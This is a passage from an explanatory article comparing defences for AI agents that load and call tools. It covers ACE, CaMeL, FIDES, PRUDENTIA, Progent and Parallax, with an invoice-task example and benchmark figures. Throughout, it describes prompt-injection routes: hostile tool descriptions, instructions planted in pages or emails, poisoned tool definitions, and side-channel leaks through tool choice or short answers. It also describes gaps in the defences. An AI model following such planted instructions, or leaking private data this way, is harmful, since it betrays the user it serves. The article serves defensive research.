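In ACE, the first planning model receives only the user's request, with no information about which tools are installed. It therefore writes placeholders for tools, each with a name, a description, and input and output types. For the designer, it might write a short program that reads her hours, passes them to an invoice formatter and emails the result.

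A second model then looks for a real tool to fill each placeholder. It judges each pairing of placeholder and tool separately, so one tool's description can't make it reject another tool. If two sets of tools would work and one needs strictly fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network, ACE chooses that set. Before running the plan, ACE checks where the data would go. In an example from the paper, it rejects a plan that would pass bank details, labelled "financial", to an email tool cleared only for "personal" data.

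Each tool runs in its own container, a restricted environment, and its output goes to the next step as plain data. No model reads that output, so if the client's page contains an instruction and the formatter copies it into the invoice, no model is there to follow it.

ACE never called the attacker's tool in any of the 1,054 InjecAgent cases. The design nearly guarantees this result, because these attacks work only if a model reads the hostile output. Task success is more informative. ACE completed 75.2 percent of the tasks when GPT-4o wrote the plan and o3-mini matched the tools, but only 47.2 percent when GPT-4o did both. More failures came from matching placeholders to tools than from running the tools. Li and colleagues give no rate for an unprotected agent on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much ACE reduces task success. The benchmark also used a fixed set of 17 ordinary tools and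 52 attacker tools.

A fixed plan limits a hostile tool to its own step, but it doesn't prevent the tool from being chosen for that step. A hostile formatter could be chosen for its better-matching description, as a hostile tool was in the Chord researchers' test of ACE, and then receive the bank details as part of the plan.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also expresses the plan as a program and checks the data's origin at each call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, hostile text can still lead the agent to email private data, whereas CaMeL can refuse that particular message because of where its contents came from. The same paper criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. ACE's planning language is also based on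 Python, but it allows only a few kinds of loop, to make such proofs easier.

Both designs have trouble when the plan should depend on what the agent reads. If the client's page says that invoices above a certain amount need an order number from a separate website, a plan based only on the designer's request would leave out that step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that a CaMeL plan can't depend on results obtained while carrying it out.

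ACE doesn't base its plan on a list of tools, so in principle it could use a tool added to the catalogue that morning as the formatter. But because the plan is fixed, ACE couldn't add a tool for a need that became apparent only halfway through the task.

### Labels checked at every call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. Every piece of data carries two labels, based on Denning's lattice. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the model combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece was, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. For example, if the designer, her client and her accountant may read one file, and the designer, her client and her lawyer may read another, only the designer and her client may read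 a summary of both.

Before each call, the host applies rules of two basic kinds:

- **Trusted action:** a call with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if everything that led to it was trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** data goes out only if every recipient may read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, then R ⊆ S.

In Kolluri and colleagues' version, a tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of these rules. A user can therefore send her own private file to a new person, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision.

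As with Denning's classes, the main practical problem is that the label on one untrusted email spreads to everything the model writes afterwards. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data from the planning model by storing it in a variable. The planning model can still pass the variable to a tool by name, or have a second model, which has no tools, read the contents and store an answer in another variable. If the planning model has to read the contents itself, it can open the variable, but its context then takes on the label.

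Costa and colleagues let a policy accept very short answers from the second model even when they come from untrusted data. For example, if the assistant only needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, the second model can answer yes or no, which leaves little room for an instruction. A host that makes the same exception for private data should limit how many answers it releases, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit code.

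### The invoice with labels

Suppose the designer keeps her hours and bank details in one billing file, which she has marked private. The task then runs as follows:

1. She requests the invoice. The host labels her request as trusted.
2. The assistant opens the client's page. The host labels its text as untrusted and readable by anyone.
3. The assistant opens the billing file, which is trusted but readable only by the designer.
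4. The model writes the arguments for the formatter. It has read both the page and the file, so the arguments are untrusted and readable only by the designer.
5. The host checks the call. The formatter's operator isn't a permitted reader and the context isn't trusted, so the call fails both rules. The host refuses it or sends it to the designer for approval.

If the designer approves, the finished invoice carries the same labels as the arguments. Only she may read it, so the assistant needs a second approval to email it to the client. She could have avoided the second request by marking the billing file as readable by the client too. The host would then allow the email but still stop the call to the formatter.

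If the host instead keeps the client's page in a variable, the context stays trusted, so Kolluri and colleagues' version lets the assistant send private data to a new recipient. The bank details go to the formatter without a prompt, even though the designer has never heard of the formatter's operator.

This happens because FIDES labels tool definitions as trusted and public. That is reasonable if a developer chose the tools in advance, and Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. But a search during the task may return a definition written by a stranger. The formal rules in FIDES can already handle this case, because they label the model's output by combining the label of the conversation with that of the tool definitions. If the host labelled the formatter's definition as untrusted, the model's output would be untrusted too, and the host would stop the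 call.

The same change would limit the effect of a poisoned description meant to steer the mail tool, but it would also make the agent more tiresome to use. After loading any unreviewed tool, it would need approval for every later action with consequences, unless the host removed the tool's definition and everything the model had written after reading it.

### What labels cost in usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' injected tasks. FIDES carried out none when it enforced its rules and 21 when it didn't, so hiding data in variables accounted for much but not all of the reduction.

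The zero result depends on the labels being correct. AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. In real use, nobody knows in advance which fields an attacker will choose. The test shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but it doesn't measure how well a host would assign them.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack:

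| Agent, running on GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. The simple averages are 50 percent for FIDES and 42 percent for the ordinary agent. Without any rules, the ordinary agent averaged 84 percent, so the protection prevented about a third of all tasks from being completed.

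Many of those failures were intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules prevent. The client's billing rules would cause the same difficulty. Other failures came from the model, which mixed up variable names or opened untrusted data it didn't need. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES from 41 to 68 percent on the travel tasks. Both models are now old, so a current one might lose less. FIDES also makes extra model calls, which add time and expense, and the researchers had not tried to make it efficient.

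Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison with an unprotected agent because the benchmark treats that agent as if a person had approved everything it does. In practice, such an agent usually has to ask for approval before it does anything important. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs to finish its tasks. Even basic labels reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the number of completed tasks.

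PRUDENTIA, the 2026 successor to FIDES, tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which makes the document count as trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on the WASP benchmark, but none of WASP's tasks requires planning based on untrusted data.

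These runs contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed that the user would approve each request. That assumption matters most for endorsement, because a user who carelessly endorses a poisoned email permits all ten actions at once. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar shortcut for private data. They preferred a separate approval for each call, because whether someone should release a file usually depends on the recipient and purpose.

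### Leaks through the choice of tool

FIDES controls data that the agent copies, but not Denning's implicit flows, such as what an observer learns from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and also exclude the timing of calls from their guarantee. To close the gap completely, a system would have to forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read something private, which would make most assistants useless.

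Loading tools at run time adds another leak of this kind. If the assistant reads the designer's accounts and then searches an outside catalogue for a debt-collection tool, the catalogue's operator can guess that a client hasn't paid, even if the search contains no name or amount. A host could treat the search as a message to the operator and apply the permitted-flow rule to it. It could also keep a copy of the catalogue and search it locally, although installing the tool might still reveal the need for it.

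### Who labels a tool nobody has seen?

A new tool needs a label for its results and a list of who may read what it receives. For any remote tool, the host can take the cautious option of labeling the results untrusted and treating the operator as an outsider, which means refusing to send private data by default. The assistant could still use the formatter to lay out a blank invoice, but it would need approval to send the designer's bank details. This default suits a tool nobody has reviewed, and its main drawback is the number of approvals it requires.

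The tool could instead declare its own labels. PRUDENTIA's model uses annotations in the tool descriptions to identify which calls have consequences and which send data out. That works in the study because Kolluri and colleagues assume the tools are trustworthy, but a hostile formatter would declare itself harmless. A host can safely accept a declaration that adds restrictions, or one that it can enforce. In ACE, developers state which privileges their tools need, and each container grants only those. A local formatter that declares no need for the network doesn't get access to it, so its developer gains nothing by lying. The host can't restrict a remote server this way.

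A model could infer labels from a tool's name, description and schema quickly enough to do so during a task, but it would be relying on text written by the tool's developer. Costa and colleagues raise a similar possibility for documents, which a system might treat as trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in them. They warn that relying too much on such judgments weakens the guarantee. The host will enforce a wrong label just as strictly as a correct one, so the user may not see the model's mistake.

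An administrator who has time to read the code and the operator's terms can make a better judgment about how to label a tool. This works for a closed catalogue, but the label describes the version reviewed, and an unannounced change to the tool can make it wrong. An open catalogue contains tools that no administrator has seen. ACE leaves much of the labelling to the user, who has to label her requests and information sources, and it can't detect a leak from a source she forgot to label.

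The safest combination is to start with the cautious default and let an administrator relax it for reviewed tools. A model could help by adding restrictions or prioritizing approval requests, but it shouldn't be able to declare on its own that a tool from an unknown source is trustworthy.

### Rules on tools and arguments

A simpler approach is to restrict the calls themselves. *Progent* (2025) checks each tool call against rules that allow or forbid it depending on its arguments. For the designer's task, the rules could allow the file reader to open only the billing folder and the mail tool to write only to her client. A rule that blocks a call can also specify what the agent should do instead.

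These rules would stop the assistant from following a planted instruction to email a stranger, but not from sending this client another client's bank details, because both the tool and the recipient are permitted. FIDES could catch that mistake if the two clients' files had different permitted readers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attack can still corrupt the text the agent shows its user.

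Developers can write general rules by hand, though *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes manual rules as prone to error. A model can write more specific rules from the user's request. Progent provides software that finds type errors and overlapping conditions in these rules, but the software can't detect whether a rule gives the agent more access than the job needs.

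Progent can also change the rules during a task by having a model decide, after a tool returns a result, whether the agent needs different permissions. This would be useful when the assistant loads the formatter, which had no rule at the start. But the model reads the tool's result, and hostile text in it could lead the model to loosen the rules. A safer version would let the model tighten the rules by itself but require the user's approval to loosen them. The formatter's first call would then need approval, as it would under the cautious default for labels.

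### Can loading tools reduce exposure?

An agent that loads tools only when it needs them can have fewer tools at any one time than an agent that starts with all of them. In Parallax, a design from 2026, the model receives only the groups of tools it requests. An assistant might request file tools first and email tools later. Until the model requests a group, hostile descriptions in that group can't influence it, and it can't call those tools by mistake.

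The protection is much weaker if the model may request any group. The agent described earlier has ten tools, which form 48 combinations of an intake tool, a private reader and a sender. If it starts with no groups loaded, it has none of these combinations at first, but an attacker can still reach all 48 if planted text can lead the model to request every group. The host can record or block these extra requests, but the misled model decides whether to make them. If the host keeps tools loaded for the rest of the conversation, exposure also never goes back down.

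Choosing the tools before the agent reads outside text works better. Costa and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, in which the model looks at the user's task before starting and removes the tools the task doesn't need. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. Tool Filter can't stop an attack that uses only tools the task needs, which may explain the remaining 20. A similar filter was much less effective against Chord's hostile tools, whose descriptions made them look necessary.

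A host could also apply the trusted-action rule to loading tools. The assistant could load the formatter before opening the client's page, or afterwards if the page had stayed in a variable that the model hadn't read. Once the model had read the page, loading another tool would require the designer's approval. This would prevent a web page from making the agent load a tool for sending data, but would also block some legitimate requests, because agents often discover which tools they need by reading.

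*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a stronger protection that doesn't depend on the model's choices. It treats the model as if an attacker already controlled it. The model can propose an action but can't carry it out, and a separate process checks every proposal first. The check also uses labels that record how sensitive the data is, so it can catch credentials moving through several steps.

Fokou tested this check by bypassing the model and sending 280 harmful actions directly to the part of the system that would carry them out. The default settings blocked 277 of them (98.9 percent) with no false alarms, and the strictest settings blocked all 280. Because the test left out the model, it did not measure whether loading tools by group reduces attacks.

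### Passing data through code

In ACE, the plan runs as code, and a result can pass from one tool to the next without entering a model's context. For example, the program can store a file reader's output in a variable, pass it to a formatter, and send the formatter's output to a mail tool. An agent that writes ordinary code and then reads everything the code prints would lose most of this protection, because the printed text enters its context.

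Hiding the data from the model prevents instructions in the data from influencing it, but the program may still pass a tool more than it needs. A plan that gives the formatter the whole billing file exposes as much as a model that pastes the file into a notes field. The model also can't detect obvious mistakes in data it can't see, such as a client's page that contains only an error message. If an approval prompt shows the model's code without filling in the variables, the designer sees the name of a variable instead of the bank details it contains.

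The environment that runs the code therefore has to do work that the model's context made visible before. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted code generator, whose output needs checking before it runs. For a program that passes data between tools, the environment has to:

- stop the program from reaching files or the network except through approved tools
- pass every message between tools through a component that checks its type and, if the design uses labels, its permitted readers
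- keep passwords and keys where the program can't read them
- limit how long each tool runs and what resources it uses
- record the actual values that pass between tools, so that a prompt or a later investigation can show them.

ACE meets several of these requirements. Its plan runs in a container that can communicate only with a central program, the orchestrator. The orchestrator starts each tool in its own container and carries all messages between containers. It checks data types, but a text field can still contain almost anything. Li and colleagues' guarantee does not cover container escapes or leaks through observable effects such as timing.

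Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code in 11 agent frameworks. In a design that passes data through code, one such flaw could let the attacker's code read the variables directly, bypassing both the labels and the fixed plan.

### After the formatter has the data

All these designs help determine whether the formatter receives the bank details. If the designer approves the call, or an administrator has cleared the tool, a remote operator can keep a copy of the details, and the host won't detect this.

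The host can reduce the harm by sending less real data. When data passes through code, for example, the host could give the formatter an invented account number of the right length and replace it with the real one on the designer's machine once the invoice comes back. The operator would still see the client's name and the amounts. The substitution works for page layout, which doesn't depend on the digits, but a tool that makes a payment needs the real number.

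Running the formatter locally in a container with no network access protects the data better, because the tool then can't send a copy to its developer. It could still hide information in the invoice, but only someone who could obtain the invoice would benefit. ACE already prefers a formatter that needs no privileges to one that needs the network.
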